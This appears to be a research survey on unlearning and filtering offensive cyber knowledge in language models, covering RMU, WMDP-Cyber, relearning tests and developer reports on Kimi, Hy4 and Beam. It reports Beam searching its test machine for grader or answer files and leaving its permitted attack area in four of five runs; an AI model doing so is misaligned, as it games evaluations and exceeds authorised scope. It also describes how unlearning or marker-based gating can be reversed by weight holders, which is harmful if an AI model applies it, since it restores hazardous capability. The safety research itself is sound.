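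Suppression can appear to damage offensive ability more than defensive ability just because the attack tasks have more steps. If an attack needs five independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it works about 59% of the time. If suppression lowers each chance to 80%, the attack works only about 33% of the time, while a one-step defensive task with the same loss falls from 90% to 80%. Researchers can allow for this by scoring individual steps as well as complete attacks and repairs.

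## Removing offensive knowledge from a model already trained

No one has run the two-way test on cyber knowledge, but unlearning experiments amount to half of it. Researchers make a trained model worse at answering questions about attacks, then check what else it has lost. Many compare their results with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method introduced with the WMDP benchmark in 2024. RMU and some later methods can lower a model's score on WMDP-Cyber almost to chance with little loss of general knowledge. Few of the experiments measure whether the model can still help defend a system. There is also good evidence that much of the offensive knowledge stays in the weights after unlearning.

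### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and a method for making a model fail them. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For cybersecurity, the forget set is passages from GitHub on the topics the questions cover, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

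The method fine-tunes a copy of the model and keeps the original for reference. For a text x, let h(x) be the copy's activations at one chosen layer and h₀(x) the original's. RMU adds two losses and adjusts the weights to make the total small:

L_forget = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here u is a random unit vector, c sets how far away the target is, and α sets the weight of the retain set.

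Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the target c·u is (0, 10). An offensive passage's activation starts at (3, 1), so its forget loss is 3² + 9² = 90. The retain loss starts at zero because the copy is still identical to the original. Training then moves the offensive passage's activation towards (0, 10). Every other forget text has the same target, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for all of them and can't use what the earlier layers computed.

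Advice on defending against the same attack starts at (3, 0.8). It belongs to neither set, so no term in the loss keeps it there. A weight change that moves (3, 1) a long way will probably move (3, 0.8) nearly as far.

Li and colleagues also described a version called CUT, which has a less arbitrary target. They gave the original model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a topic such as penetration testing, and subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones. CUT pushes the model's activations on the forget texts in that direction, away from expertise. On the open-weight model Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 42.9% to 24.9%, where guessing among four answers gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test that covers 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Of three older methods, the one that most reduced WMDP-Cyber accuracy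 lowered it only to 34.0%, and it lowered MMLU accuracy to 41.5%.

Among MMLU's subjects, the general computer science score held up, but the score on the computer-security questions, which are introductory, dropped sharply. Li and colleagues say the method "unlearns too much". They attribute this to the retain set, because its Wikipedia articles give the method little indication of which security knowledge to keep.

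One remedy would be to add harmless security texts to the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected such texts, but they found that the model forgot more when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because it relearned the unwanted material from similar texts. This would be expected if offensive and defensive knowledge share structure, but the harmless texts may also simply have contained some of the same facts.

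### What an average score hides

Most later studies report a single MMLU score, which is a very poor measure of defensive knowledge. If a model's accuracy in computer security fell from 70% to the 25% expected from guessing, an equally weighted average of all 57 subjects would drop by 45/57, or about 0.8 points, which a reader would take for a minor side effect.

In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its average MMLU accuracy fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU lowered them to 28.2% and 57.5% on the same model. The new method did better on both, but its MMLU loss of 0.85 points is still large enough to hide a complete loss of computer security knowledge.

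The method's design gives some reason to worry about this. It sorts the forget texts into clusters by topic and stores the average activations for each cluster. When a user's question is similar enough to a cluster, the method rotates the model's activations away from that cluster's direction. All other questions go through the unmodified model, and few MMLU questions are about hacking, so the MMLU average should stay high whatever happens to security questions. The program that measures similarity places texts on the same topic close together, regardless of wording. A question about detecting an attack may therefore trigger the rotation as readily as one about carrying it out.

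*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) has the same weakness. On two open-weight models, its method scored lower than RMU on WMDP-Cyber and slightly higher on MMLU. The stated focus is MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but the results combine them in one figure, and the retain set is again Wikitext.

### Doubts about WMDP-Cyber

The WMDP-Cyber score, the other half of the usual comparison, also has problems. Its questions cover four stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a flaw and building an exploit, launching it, and keeping control of the machine unnoticed. Li and colleagues put most weight on the second stage because writing an exploit for a valuable target takes great skill and sometimes years, whereas people with much less skill can use one packaged by someone else.

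At that stage, the questions test whether a model can reason about assembly and source code, interpret network packets and files, and say what well-known security tools are for. Malware analysts and incident responders need all of these skills. Li and colleagues tried to choose mainly offensive material but warn that unlearning cyber knowledge "may harm defenders as much as attackers". They propose giving approved security professionals the original model and everyone else the unlearned one, which works only if the developer keeps the weights private.

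Li and colleagues also avoided the most dangerous knowledge, since publishing it would have helped attackers. The questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, lies near it or forms part of it. To check that this works as a proxy, they used 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. That supports the biology part of the benchmark, but it doesn't show that a model that fails WMDP-Cyber would also fail to write an exploit, which involves much more than picking one of four answers.

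Some of the questions aren't about attacks at all. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people rate a sample of 128 and judged 20 of them harmless. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks which program compresses files. A model that had lost only dangerous knowledge should still answer these. Gemma 2 9B, the model they studied, scored 58% on the whole test. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the other 108, it would score

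(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

Easley and Farquhar consider 58% a cautious assumption because the harmless questions tend to be basic. If the model knew the answers to all 20, the floor would be 37%. Because the sample is small, the true share of harmless questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 22%. Even at 9%, the floor would be 28% under the 58% assumption.

A score of 25% is therefore a bad sign. The same calculation for Zephyr-7B, which started at 42.9%, gives a floor of about 28%. CUT's 24.9% is below that floor, which suggests that the model lost ordinary computing knowledge as well as offensive knowledge. Turani and colleagues' 26.5% is also slightly below it, though by little more than chance could explain. Studies that rank methods by how close they come to 25% therefore favor methods that remove ordinary computing knowledge too.

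Easley and Farquhar's own method trains a model to represent a request for unwanted knowledge in the same way as a harmless request. It brought Gemma 2 9B down to 37%. That would be ideal if the model had kept every harmless answer and lost every harmful one, but a model that had lost some of each could get the same score. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by scoring the harmful and harmless questions separately.

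The 20 questions test general computing, so removing that knowledge would clearly be a mistake. The audit does not settle the harder question of how many of the other 108 test something a defender needs. That is a matter of judgement, and the answer could be most of them.

### Tests that pair harmful and harmless uses

Some newer benchmarks try to directly measure differences that average scores hide. Kale and Harris (2026) argue in *ConceptGuard* that the usual forget and retain sets are largely unrelated, so a method can score well by removing a whole subject. Their benchmark has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, and each pair matches a harmful use of a concept with a harmless use of the same concept. Cybersecurity is the largest group, with 302 pairs, followed by social engineering (deceiving people to get access or information) with 219.

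Kale and Harris first fine-tuned models on both halves of every pair, then used four unlearning methods to remove the harmful half. Another language model rated how harmful the answers to harmful requests were and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were, each from 0 to 1. The second score minus the first shows how well the model separates the two uses. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all concepts:

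| Treatment | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless answers only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers and most of the useful ones. RMU was the best of the four methods on this model, but it achieved only half the separation of a model never trained on the harmful half. Ordinary refusal training also beat RMU, although the comparison favors refusal training because it used the harmful requests together with model refusals.

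How well a concept was separated depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts on a small Qwen model under three of the four methods, and among the three worst on Llama under all four. If this holds for cyber skills, a measurement of their entanglement in one model can't be assumed to apply to others. RMU also did better on larger Qwen models, with differences of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.53 at 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. The larger models separated the two uses better even before fine-tuning, so only part of this improvement is due to unlearning.

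The benchmark is a limited guide to real offensive skill. The models had learned the harmful answers through fine-tuning shortly before the removal, and knowledge from the main training may be more deeply embedded. An older model, GPT-3.5, wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method could partly tell them apart by style. Kale and Harris also left out inherently malicious activities, so the benchmark covers moderate harms such as fraud but not the most dangerous ones.

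*BLUR* (2025) makes the test harder in another way, by combining a question the model should fail with one it should answer in the same prompt. Methods that look highly effective on separate questions often stop working when the questions are combined, even in simple ways. Security work often involves such combinations, as Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in showed.

*PreUnlearn* (2026) found that unlearning does the most damage to knowledge close in meaning to the forget set, and that the damage fades with distance but doesn't stop at the boundary of a subject. The study could partly predict the damage before unlearning, which would be useful to developers. The best predictors were measures of how the forget set relates to the test material. This fits Wybitul and colleagues' finding that biology was easier to remove cleanly from models that stored it more separately. The results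 also suggest that removing offensive security knowledge will usually damage defensive security most, because the two subjects are so close.

### Protecting the directions that harmless requests use

If damage comes from changing directions that both kinds of text share, a developer could try to avoid changing those directions. Ronchetti (2026) does this with Kale and Harris's pairs in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*.

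Ronchetti first runs about 2,000 harmless requests through the model and records the activations h that enter a weight matrix W at every token. Averaging the products h·hᵀ gives a matrix K. The eigenvectors of K with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the harmless activations have the most squared length. Ronchetti keeps enough of these eigenvectors to cover 95% of the total squared length. They span the benign subspace and form the columns of a matrix V.

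The second step is a projection. The matrix

P = I − V·Vᵀ

removes from any activation the part that lies in the benign subspace and leaves the rest. Instead of changing the weights from W to W + ΔW, the method changes them to W + ΔW·P. If an activation lies entirely in the benign subspace, P·h is zero, so the new weights treat it exactly as the old ones did.

In the third step, the developer chooses ΔW to damage the unwanted knowledge. One version of the method trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the weights, to predict 800 passages from the cyber forget set badly. The other version finds the main directions of the offensive activations and subtracts whatever part of them P lets through, which requires no training.

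A two-dimensional example shows the idea's appeal and its main difficulty. Suppose the harmless activations all lie along the first axis. Projection turns a defensive text at (3, 0) into (0, 0), so the edit can't affect it. It turns an offensive text at (3, 1) into (0, 1), so the edit can respond only to the second coordinate, although the first makes up 90% of the squared length. If the first coordinate represents how a flaw works and the second represents that the user wants to attack, the edit can make the model react differently to attackers. It can't remove the model's understanding of the flaw, because the method protects the first coordinate.

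Ronchetti tested four small open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. The first column below is the share of harmless requests a model answered minus the share of harmful ones it answered. All figures are for the trained version at the 95% setting.

| Model | Gap in answering | WMDP-Cyber | Average MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
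| Granite-4.2-3B | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

The method cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered from 22.5% to 3.9%, but left its knowledge of attacks almost unchanged. Ronchetti accepts that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. The results for SmolLM support this. SmolLM hardly ever refused before, so the method had no existing tendency to strengthen, and the model still answered nearly everything afterwards.

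Only Granite lost much offensive knowledge, and it also lost about 20 points on MMLU. MMLU fell in every setting where WMDP-Cyber dropped substantially. Ronchetti could preserve more general knowledge by enlarging the benign subspace, but this removed less offensive knowledge.

The study reports an accuracy of at least 99.6% on harmless requests at this setting. This figure measures how often the model answers instead of refusing, regardless of whether the answer is right. Granite scored 99.8% on this measure after unlearning, even though its MMLU accuracy had collapsed to 32%, not far above guessing. If a defender had asked that model for a patch, it would have replied, but the reply would quite possibly have been useless.

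Ronchetti also measured the size of the benign subspace to check whether protecting it would leave room for unlearning. In the layers the method edits, 8% of the dimensions hold 95% of the benign activations' squared length, an estimate based on 100 requests. Elsewhere in the models, the share of dimensions needed grew from 4% with 10 requests to 27% with 500, so more varied defensive material might need considerably more space. Even if the benign subspace is small, offensive activations could lie mostly inside it, as in the two-number example. The study doesn't report how much of their squared length falls inside the benign subspace, which would show whether they do.

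The training and test data also don't match. The method trained on cyber passages, but only about 12% of Kale and Harris's pairs are about cybersecurity, which would be about 60 of the 519 test pairs if the test set has the same mix. Most of the improvement on Qwen must therefore come from refusing requests about other subjects, such as fraud or disinformation. That looks more like a general increase in caution than the removal of particular knowledge. The study also didn't compare the method with RMU.

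### Relearning tests

After unlearning, a model that fails questions about attacks may have lost the knowledge, or may still hold it in a form that its later layers no longer use. A relearning test tries to distinguish the two by briefly retraining the model on related material. If the knowledge comes back after a few examples, most of it was probably still in the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it the same way, so the test also imitates a realistic attack.

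The retraining material must not contain the answers to the test questions, or the test would measure ordinary learning. Suppose a model has unlearned facts about a hundred security tools, and a researcher retrains it on fifty of them. If its knowledge of the other fifty also returns, the retraining must have restored access to those facts, since it didn't include them. The researcher can also compare the model with one that never had the knowledge, trained on the same material for the same time. If the unlearned model recovers in 50 steps and the other needs 5,000, the unlearning mostly suppressed the knowledge, whereas if both need about as long, it came close to removing it.

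Li and colleagues initially had reason to think their method did more than suppress the knowledge. Linear probes on the unlearned models picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one biology question and one cyber question. The search got the original Yi-34B model to answer within 50 steps, but the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Neither test changed the models' weights, however. The paper was mainly concerned with closed models, whose users normally can't change the weights.

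Tests that do change the model had different results. Kale and Harris cite work by Jakub Łucki and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning the model, or deleting certain directions from its activations, can undo most of RMU's effect. Shone and Dunlap's experiments with restoring neurons also support this finding. The failed probes don't contradict it, because linear probes can miss nonlinear structure and RMU is designed to scramble the activations they examined.

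Other methods don't try to remove the knowledge. Turani and colleagues leave the weights untouched and apply a rotation, so anyone who has the weights can recover the original model by switching the rotation off. Easley and Farquhar say their method can't stop an attacker who later fine-tunes the model, and that the knowledge may be "rendered inexpressible" rather than removed.

Ronchetti reports better results from a relearning test on Qwen3.5-4B. After unlearning, the model trained for 100 steps on 200 cyber passages that the unlearning had not used. Ordinary unlearning, without the projection, had lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 49.4% to 47.3%. Accuracy regained more than half of this loss within 30 steps and reached 49.8% by the end. Unlearning with the projection had lowered accuracy to 48.2%, and it did not recover during the retraining.

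The score differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. WMDP-Cyber has 1,987 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,987), or about 1.1 points. The projected version was supposed to recover a loss of 1.2 points, or 24 questions, and recovering half of it would have meant 12 more right answers. The standard error of the change may be smaller than 1.1 points because the model answered the same questions each time, but the study gives no estimate of it. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin and recommends longer tests that retrain all the weights.

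A more basic problem is that a relearning test is informative only when the model has lost much of the knowledge being tested, and this one still had nearly all its offensive knowledge. The lack of recovery might mean that the method resists relearning, or just that there was little to relearn. Granite lost ten points and would have been a better subject, though its general knowledge was so badly damaged that a slow recovery would have been hard to interpret.

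If a model relearns the knowledge quickly, the knowledge was still there. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that it was removed, because it shows only that one training method didn't work, and a group with more data or better settings might succeed.

### Keeping the knowledge and controlling when it appears

*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes leaving hazardous knowledge in the model instead of removing it, on the premise that a model refuses more precisely if it still has the knowledge it is refusing to share. Its method, Token Inoculation, ties that knowledge to a special marker that only the developer can insert.

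The researchers gave every sentence in a set of biology papers a hazard score, based on whether its wording was closer to laboratory manipulation or to clinical medicine. They continued training the model on these papers, placing the marker before each sentence that scored above a threshold, about 40% of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions. The model learned to answer when the marker preceded the reply and to refuse when the marker was absent, as it is in normal use.

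On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below random guessing because refusals count as wrong. Accuracy on a selection of MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training, which used the same refusals but no marked answers, cut the WMDP biology score to 1.9% and the MMLU score to 47.9%. RMU's scores were 22.9% and 72.7%, both slightly worse than the first method's.

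The difference from RMU was clearer when the models had to write their own answers. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports that the Token Inoculation model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions. The RMU model refused almost none and usually gave a wrong answer, but a wrong answer can still contain useful details. Three language models judged whether each answer contained dangerous practical information. At least one judge found some in 13.8% of the RMU model's answers and 6.9% of the Token Inoculation model's. On the 142 questions with the most dangerous correct answers, the figures were 38.7% and 8.5%. A multiple-choice score near chance can therefore make an unlearned model look safer than it is.

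Token Inoculation still has a cost for legitimate users. In the same test it refused 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, compared with 48.2% for plain refusal training. The study defines the selectivity of refusals as

selectivity = 1 − (share of ordinary questions refused / share of hazardous questions refused)

This gives 1 − 30.1/87.9, or 0.66, for Token Inoculation and 1 − 48.2/94.7, or 0.49, for plain refusal training.

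To test whether knowledge makes refusals more selective, the researchers varied how many of the 2,000 marked answers were correct, from 30% to 100%, and kept the refusals the same. Models that retained more of their hazardous knowledge also refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs. In a version with longer written answers, the correlation was 0.68 across 15 runs. Knowledge may not be the whole explanation, because training on wrong answers could have impaired the models in other ways. But if the result holds, partial unlearning that weakens a model's knowledge of attacks may also make it worse at telling an attacker's request from a defender's.

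The researchers repeated the procedure for cybersecurity, using their division between practical and other cyber text to mark about 35% of the sentences. They had to add a large amount of harmless security text and nearly 3,000 harmless security questions, which the biology version hadn't needed. They said that harmless and hazardous knowledge lie closer together in security, so the model would otherwise refuse too much. They didn't measure that closeness, but the need for extra data is some practical evidence for it.

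Unlike most of the WMDP-Cyber studies, this one plots accuracy on MMLU's computer-security questions separately. At the levels of accuracy it reached on hazardous questions, Token Inoculation kept more computer-security knowledge than the unlearning and refusal methods did. The cyber results appear only in a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Answering MMLU's questions is also very different from patching a program or tracing an intrusion.

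The method works only if the developer controls the marker. A user gains nothing by typing it into a question, because the model has learned to respond to it only at the start of its own reply. In the biology version, the model refused 88.8% of hazardous questions that included the marker. Someone who has the weights can put the marker at the start of the reply. With the marker there, the model answered 80.4% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, slightly more than before the training. The method could suit a closed model that serves vetted defenders and the public from the same weights. The researchers say that an open-weight release would need other defences that act on the weights.

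## Leaving offensive material out of training

Refusal training, rotations and hidden markers leave offensive knowledge in the weights, where anyone who downloads the model can get at it. Data filtering is meant to stop the model from learning it. In experiments with small models, filtering kept out dangerous biology knowledge far more durably than unlearning did. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Reflection each reported similar filtering for cyberattacks in large models. Moonshot also compared its model with an unfiltered version and found that the filtered model kept most of the ability to attack.

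### Three stages at which developers can filter

Developers train large models in stages, and each stage needs a different kind of filter. Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection released in November 2026, is a typical example.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. According to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, including web pages, code and scientific writing. Nobody can read that much, so developers filter it with keyword lists and small classifiers. A developer who later finds that the filter missed something has to repeat the training, which is expensive, or fall back on unlearning.

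Mid-training uses a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text to strengthen particular skills. For Beam, these included competitive programming, software engineering and terminal use (controlling a computer by typing commands). Filtering is easier at this stage because the developer picks the sources.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a test environment, a program or another model scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Beam made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. A document filter can't catch what a model learns this way, so to keep offensive skills out, the developer has to leave out tasks such as breaking into a practice server. Z.ai instead let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments specifically to make it better at finding flaws, Axios reported.

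### How a gap in the data tests entanglement

Filtering experiments, unlike unlearning experiments, test whether a model trained without data about attacks can still learn to attack from ordinary code, defensive advice and general reasoning. They reveal little about which directions in activation space attack and defence share.

The cleanest experiment trains two models in the same way, except that one never gets the offensive material. Let A_full be the unfiltered model's score on a test of attack skills, A_filtered the filtered model's score, and A₀ the score of a model with no relevant skill. The share of the ability that survives is

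share = (A_filtered − A₀) / (A_full − A₀)

On a test with four possible answers, A₀, the score expected from guessing, is 25%. If the unfiltered model scores 65% and the filtered one 35%, the share of above-chance performance that remains is (35 − 25)/(65 − 25), or 0.25. When a model must produce a working exploit, A₀ is usually close to zero. The same calculation for patching or malware analysis shows how much defensive ability is lost to filtering.

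A share near 0 means the model needed the offensive material. A share near 1 is ambiguous, because the model may have built the skill from other material or learned it from offensive text that the filter missed. If 0.1% of Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens (23.8 billion) were about carrying out attacks, even a filter that caught 95% of them would let through about 1.2 billion.

Training several models with increasingly strict filters could show whether the surviving offensive skill came from text the filters missed or from code and defensive material. The share of the skill that survives should keep falling towards zero in the first case and level off well above zero in the second. Very strict filters also remove a lot of harmless security text, so researchers would also need comparison models that lose an equal amount of randomly chosen code. Otherwise a drop might only mean that the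 model had less code to learn from.

### What filtering achieved in biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Their filters searched for telltale keywords, and some versions also used a classifier to judge the flagged documents. Filtering removed about 8 to 9% of the data, most of it presumably harmless, because dangerous biology can't make up nearly that much of a general collection of text.

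The filtered models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as protections added after the original training could withstand.

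The test shows resistance up to 300 million tokens, and a group with more text and computing power could exceed that. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This supports one of Zhuo and colleagues' objections to filtering, that an agent can look up what its training left out. The finding about side effects concerns unrelated abilities, but a defender cares about skills closely related to the ones removed.

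The result still shows that these models did not work out the missing knowledge from general biology and chemistry alone. Much of that knowledge consists of specific facts about organisms and laboratory methods that people discovered by experiment, and a model could hardly derive them from first principles.

Filtering works less well when documents are mislabelled. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) addressed this problem with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Wybitul and colleagues later used SGTM too, but Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved part of the network after training. When some labels were wrong, this removed biology knowledge from small models trained on Wikipedia with less damage to other subjects than filtering did. The reserved part tends to store what the model learns from biology articles that a filter would miss.

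Fully restoring a model's knowledge of biology took seven times as many retraining steps after SGTM as after RMU. SGTM is appealing for cyber because it is this hard to undo and because it tolerates bad labels. A report on a past break-in can teach both an attacker and a defender, so two careful people might label it differently.

### Why cyber is harder to leave out

Virology contributes little to a coding assistant, so a developer can remove much of it from the training data without harming the product. Code is different, because the ability to write and repair software is much of what AI developers sell. Reflection, for example, built Beam specifically for coding, reasoning and long tasks with software tools. A filter that removed everything an attacker could learn from would also remove much of the material on how programs use memory, how networks carry messages and how servers check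 passwords.

Offensive material also comes mixed with code that developers want to train on. Public software projects keep a history of their changes, including security fixes. Lee's experiment with Firefox showed that a capable model can work backwards from a fix to an exploit. A developer could leave out every published exploit and still include thousands of examples of flawed code paired with its fix. Removing those examples would also remove some of the best material for learning to patch.

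The most important difference is that a model can practise attacking software on a computer, but can't check a laboratory method there. It can run a command, read the error message and try something else, and running an exploit shows within seconds whether it works. Reinforcement learning on ordinary software engineering rewards the same habits of exploring an unfamiliar system, guessing the cause of a problem and testing the guess.

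Beam showed some of these habits in a biology test. Its task was to divide DNA sequences into fragments, but it also searched the test computer for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful. Searching a machine for useful files is also an ordinary early step in an intrusion, and a model could easily learn to do it without training on any text about hacking.

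In another test, the AI security company Gray Swan gave Beam an exercise that it could finish only by leaving the part of the system it had permission to attack. Beam left that area in four of five attempts. When it could solve the exercise without leaving, it stayed within the permitted area in all five attempts. The sample is very small, but the behaviour seems to come more from a tendency to persist until a task is finished than from training on break-in manuals, so removing such manuals might not change it much.

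### What the three developers left out

| Model | Material left out | Related material or skills kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Cyber-related text and practice tasks | General coding |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | Exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing | Finding software flaws and helping to fix them |
| Beam (Reflection) | Collections of exploits, malware source code and operational tradecraft | Software engineering, competitive programming and terminal use |

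Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, found that it had unintentionally been training on cyber material. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the mid-training data and reinforcement-learning environments included security text and vulnerability-research tasks, which Moonshot then removed from both. This suggests that security work is closely mixed with ordinary programming in the data that developers collect.

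The Indian Express describes the removal more broadly, as covering the "training corpus" and the reinforcement-learning environments. If Moonshot instead filtered only from mid-training onwards, the model had already been trained on whatever its pretraining data contained about attacks, and the filter mainly removed later, more concentrated training text and reinforcement-learning tasks on the subject.

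Tencent limited Hy4's security training to defensive uses, such as identifying flaws and helping to fix them, according to Sunil and Baptista's 4 November report, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. The excluded areas in the table come from a shorter version of the story that Reuters ran under the same title.

Of the three, Hy4 comes closest to directly testing whether attack skills develop from defensive ones. If a model trained this way could not write exploits, that would be good evidence that exploit writing is a separate skill that needs its own training data.

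It is less clear what Reflection did. The chapter on cyber risk in the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists exploit collections, malware source code and tradecraft among the material the company excludes. But the passage on filtering pretraining data mentions only duplicates, personal information, sexual content and other unsuitable material, and describes "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" as a future addition. Reflection may have declined to collect datasets devoted to attacks but not searched the rest of its data for similar text, in which case a lot of offensive material could have come in with ordinary web pages and code.

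Beam's biology results fit this reading. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. The test's makers give 31% as a reference for human experts. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a targeted filter can keep such knowledge low, although its models were much smaller than Beam. Reflection evidently left a lot of hazardous biology in its pretraining data, whatever it removed.

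### How much of the ability to attack remained

Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The model scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Taking A₀ as zero, the surviving share is 81.0/90.5, or about 0.90.

The 0.90 figure may understate the effect on harder attacks, because when a model solves nearly every task, most tasks are too easy to reveal a moderate loss of skill. Comparing odds, the ratio of successes to failures, is one way to allow for this. Filtering cut the odds of success from 9.5 (90.5/9.5) to 4.3 (81.0/19.0), which multiplied them by about 0.45. If it did the same on tasks that the unfiltered version solved 30% of the time, the success rate there would fall to about 16%, a much more useful reduction. This estimate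 assumes that the odds change by the same factor at every level of difficulty. That assumption is common in the theory of testing, but only a harder test could confirm it for this model.

The number of tasks in Moonshot's test also matters. With 200 separate tasks, the 9.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the evidence that filtering had any effect would be weak. Moonshot presumably gave both versions the same tasks, which may reduce the uncertainty somewhat.

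The two versions of Moonshot's model probably shared their pretraining and separated afterwards, because Moonshot is unlikely to have trained a model of this size from scratch twice just to have a comparison. If so, both versions had learned from the same general text about attacks, and the experiment measured how much the later cyber training added, not how much a model would learn from code alone. The surviving share of 0.90 would then not be strong support for Zhuo and colleagues' view that attack skills come mainly from general reasoning and coding.

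Researchers could test where K3.1 Pro's remaining exploit skills came from by training four versions of a smaller model, with offensive material filtered from the pretraining data, the later stages, both or neither. If filtering both reduced exploit skills far more than filtering the later stages alone, much of K3.1 Pro's remaining ability probably came from offensive text in pretraining. If the extra filtering made little difference, general programming skill would be the better explanation.

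K3.1 Pro also outperformed its predecessor, Kimi K3, despite the filtering. K3 had already solved some long attack scenarios in tests that the security company Irregular described in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The new model's other improvements therefore added more attack skill than the filtering took away. If that pattern continues, filtering the later stages of training would make each generation less dangerous than it could have been, but still more dangerous than the last.

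The published evidence on Hy4 is mostly a description of Tencent's own tests. Sunil and Baptista reported that Tencent's internal security specialists found no sign that the model posed higher risks in helping users break into software or get around protections. The meaning of "higher" depends on what Hy4 was compared with, because a model that is no more dangerous than a very capable rival could still write working exploits.

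Tencent may have made a better comparison possible. In August it released an open-weight preview of Hy4, which it said was trained on data it had developed with experts in several fields, including security. If the preview's training included the areas that Tencent later excluded, outside researchers could compare the two versions once the final weights are public. They would have to account for anything else that changed between August and November.

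Reflection tested Beam on 50 challenges from Irregular. In each challenge, a model has up to 1,000 commands to break into a sealed test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard ones among the models tested, though no model solved more than 6. It failed the single expert challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50.

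Beam's result on the easy challenges is the strangest, because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. The missing exploit collections might explain this, since easy challenges tend to reuse well-known techniques that a model can learn from published examples, while hard ones depend more on reasoning. Refusals might also explain it, because Reflection also trained Beam to turn down cyber requests and the scoring counts a refusal as a failure. With only 14 challenges, chance may play a part, and Reflection notes that its software for running the model was not tuned for security work.

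Isolating the effect of filtering would require a second Beam trained with the excluded material left in. Comparing Beam with other companies' models can't isolate it, because the models differ in size, data and almost everything else.

Irregular also ran its own evaluation of Beam, using private challenges in vulnerability research, network attacks and evasion, as well as longer operations. Beam's average success rate on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, but it completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam could give skilled attackers limited help with narrow tasks. Evasion depends heavily on the kind of operational tradecraft that Reflection says it excluded, yet Beam averaged at least 43% on evasion tasks. It either learned a fair amount about evasion from other sources or could work out much of what it needed.

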